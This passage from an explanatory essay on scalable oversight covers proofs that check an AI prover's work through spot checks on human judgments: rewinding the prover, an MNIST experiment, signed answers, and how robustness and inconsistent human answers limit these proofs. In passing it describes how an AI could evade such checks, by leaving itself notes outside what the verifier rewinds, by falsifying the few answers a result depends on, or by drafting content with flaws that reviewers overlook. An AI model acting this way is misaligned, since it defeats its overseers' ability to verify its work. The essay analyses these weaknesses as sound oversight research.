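The paper also covers oracles that follow a low-degree polynomial. For these, the verifier needs only one question and the computation need not be robust. A database can be extended to such a polynomial. But there is no reason to think human judgment follows one, and a person still couldn't answer the question about a smoking status of 17.

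### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient way to keep the record fixed. If the prover is an AI model that the verifier runs, the verifier can save the model's state and restore it later. For example, the verifier asks for entry 17, restores the saved state, and asks for entry 4,012. The restored model has no memory of the first request, so that request cannot affect its second answer. The answers are the same as if the model had written the whole record in advance. Irving's protocol for systematic errors resets a copy of Bob for a similar reason.

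This removes the need for cryptography in these proofs. Guan and colleagues see that as an advantage because AI is increasing scrutiny of cryptographic assumptions, and they cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's October 2026 papers on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But the guarantee fails if the model can leave itself notes somewhere the verifier does not rewind.

At ε = 2%, people answer 90 questions in one run of their basic protocol, which accepts a false result at most a third of the time. Three runs take 270 questions and reduce that to about 4%. The total is more than 149 because the basic protocol also allows for errors in the proof about the record. Extra work by the machines, rather than more questions, could reduce those errors. The honest prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation.

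### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small image classifier instead of a person. It predicts the digit from six pixels of an image and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and reports whether most of the predictions are a particular digit, such as 7.

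The largest computation used 2²⁶ views, or about 67 million. The verifier needed a median of about 76 questions at every size, with roughly a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result. So few were enough because about 31% of the classifier's answers would have to change to alter a typical result. At the largest size, the verifier used 840,000 times fewer questions than the full computation and took 12% as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as the full computation.

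The experiment shows that the protocol runs and that the number of questions stays flat, as theory predicts. It gives little evidence about which useful tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the result was robust to changes in at least an eighth of the answers. They point out that for a plain majority vote, the verifier could have estimated the result without a prover by asking a similar number of random questions. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, which their test computations did not do.

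The classifier also gave the same answer every time it received the same input, because Guan and colleagues had computed its answers in advance and the protocol looked them up in a table.

### Secret checks and signed answers

The protocols above let the verifier choose checks after the prover has fixed its answers. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) studies proofs without this exchange. The prover keeps a short proof and updates it after each step, which would suit an AI assistant that works with someone over several weeks. The verifier can't draw random checks later, so it draws them at the start and hides the choice in a private key.

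Goldwasser and Kalai show that secrecy is hard to avoid, using the example of a majority vote over Q oracle answers. If anyone can check the proof with a fixed public procedure that makes far fewer than Q oracle queries, a cheating prover can get a false result accepted, unless the public setup data is about as long as the input. Updating the proof as the work proceeds also requires a stronger form of robustness, in which a false claim about any intermediate state would require many wrong answers. A computation may lack this property even if its final result is robust.

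They also offer a way to do without robustness. Whoever answers a question signs the question and answer with a digital signature that the prover cannot forge. The verifier then asks no questions, and the proof works even if the verdict on the contract depends on a single clause. But lawyers must already have judged every clause that the computation queries and signed their answers. The method is useful when the answers exist anyway, as in a database, or when several auditors want to check the same result. It doesn't reduce the number of human judgments needed the first time.

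### Answers that do not stay put

Treating people as an oracle solves the problem of outside knowledge, because soundness holds whatever knowledge a lawyer draws on to answer. But the honest prover's task becomes harder, because it has to predict those answers to fill in the record.

The answers must also stay the same. Guan and colleagues define an oracle as a fixed function whose answers do not depend on earlier questions. Suppose the record contains the answers that people usually give, but on each check there is a 1% chance that the person answers differently. A true result then survives 149 checks with probability

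0.99¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.22

The same happens if people always answer consistently but the model mispredicts 1% of their answers. For a true result to pass 95% of the time, people and the record can disagree on at most about one question in 2,900.

A verifier could allow for some disagreement. If people depart from their usual answer 1% of the time, independently, a rule that makes 600 checks and accepts up to ten mismatches keeps the chances of rejecting a true result and of accepting a false one each below 5%. This becomes impractical if people waver much more. In the small experiment described earlier, people repeated 68% of their choices between chatbot replies, as expected if they departed from their usual answer about 20% of the time. At that rate, telling a true result from a false one would take about 12,000 checks, more than the contract has clauses. Taking the majority answer from several people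 would make each check more consistent but require more human judgments.

One advantage of spot checks over the reviews in earlier sections is that the verifier can ask a lawyer about a clause without showing the recorded answer, so the lawyer cannot simply approve that answer. But a lawyer who has become stricter since the model learned to predict lawyers' answers will still reject honest work.

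### Where robustness might come from

*How to Avoid Debate* argues that it is natural to expect robustness when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that a few different answers would overturn means little. The paper suggests that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. It leaves to later work a formal version of this idea and which realistic tasks are robust.

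Redundancy works well when a result depends on one question. If 99 people answer it, changing the majority may take as many as 50 false answers, about half of the total. Redundancy works much less well for the contract. If 99 lawyers judge each clause, the computation includes 990,000 questions, but a prover can still hide a bad clause by falsifying at most 50 answers about it, or about 0.005% of the total. The spot check would then need about 59,000 questions, nearly six per clause, so having one lawyer read the whole contract would take less work.

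Repeating questions helps only if every way of reaching a false result requires many false answers. This holds for questions such as whether most of a company's customers have a valid complaint, as long as the share isn't close to half. But random sampling can answer those without a prover. The proofs are most valuable for tasks where a long analysis builds on many judgments and no small group of them decides the outcome. Nobody has yet shown that an important oversight task fits this description.

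If the assumption is wrong, the proof won't reveal it. A false result that depends on one wrong answer will probably pass all 149 checks. Guan and colleagues could calculate how robust their results were because they had all of the classifier's answers. Doing the same calculation for people would require asking them every question.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on a related assumption, that small changes in the probabilities fed into a computation do not change the result much. A failure of the assumption does less harm in that protocol, because the system gives no answer, which makes it less useful but doesn't produce a false result.

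### People's answers as the standard

All of these proofs, whether they use one prover or two, define the correct result as the one the computation would give with people's answers, so they offer no protection if those answers are wrong.

Redundancy can make this worse. Suppose 60% of lawyers share a misconception about a clause. A single lawyer chosen at random gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, and a majority vote of 99 gives it about 98% of the time. Rephrasing the question won't help if the misconception is about the law rather than the wording. The computation is then very robust, and an honest prover can easily prove the wrong result.

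Robustness does protect against misconceptions that affect few of the questions. Suppose the computation gives the right result as long as no more than 2% of the answers it uses are wrong, and people are wrong about 0.5% of its questions. To produce a false result, the prover must then falsify more than another 1.5% of the answers, and 199 checks would catch this 95% of the time. It matters which questions the 0.5% refers to, as it does for Irving's assumption about the fraction of wrong answers, because misconceptions tend to cluster. The safety case for debate assumes that human answers are reliable enough on the questions people must judge.

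The AI system may also influence which mistakes matter. In a spot check, the computation determines the wording of each question, so the prover cannot add a persuasive argument. But if the same system drafted the contract, it could have chosen clauses whose flaws lawyers would overlook. The claim that lawyers would approve every clause would then be true, and the system could prove it honestly.
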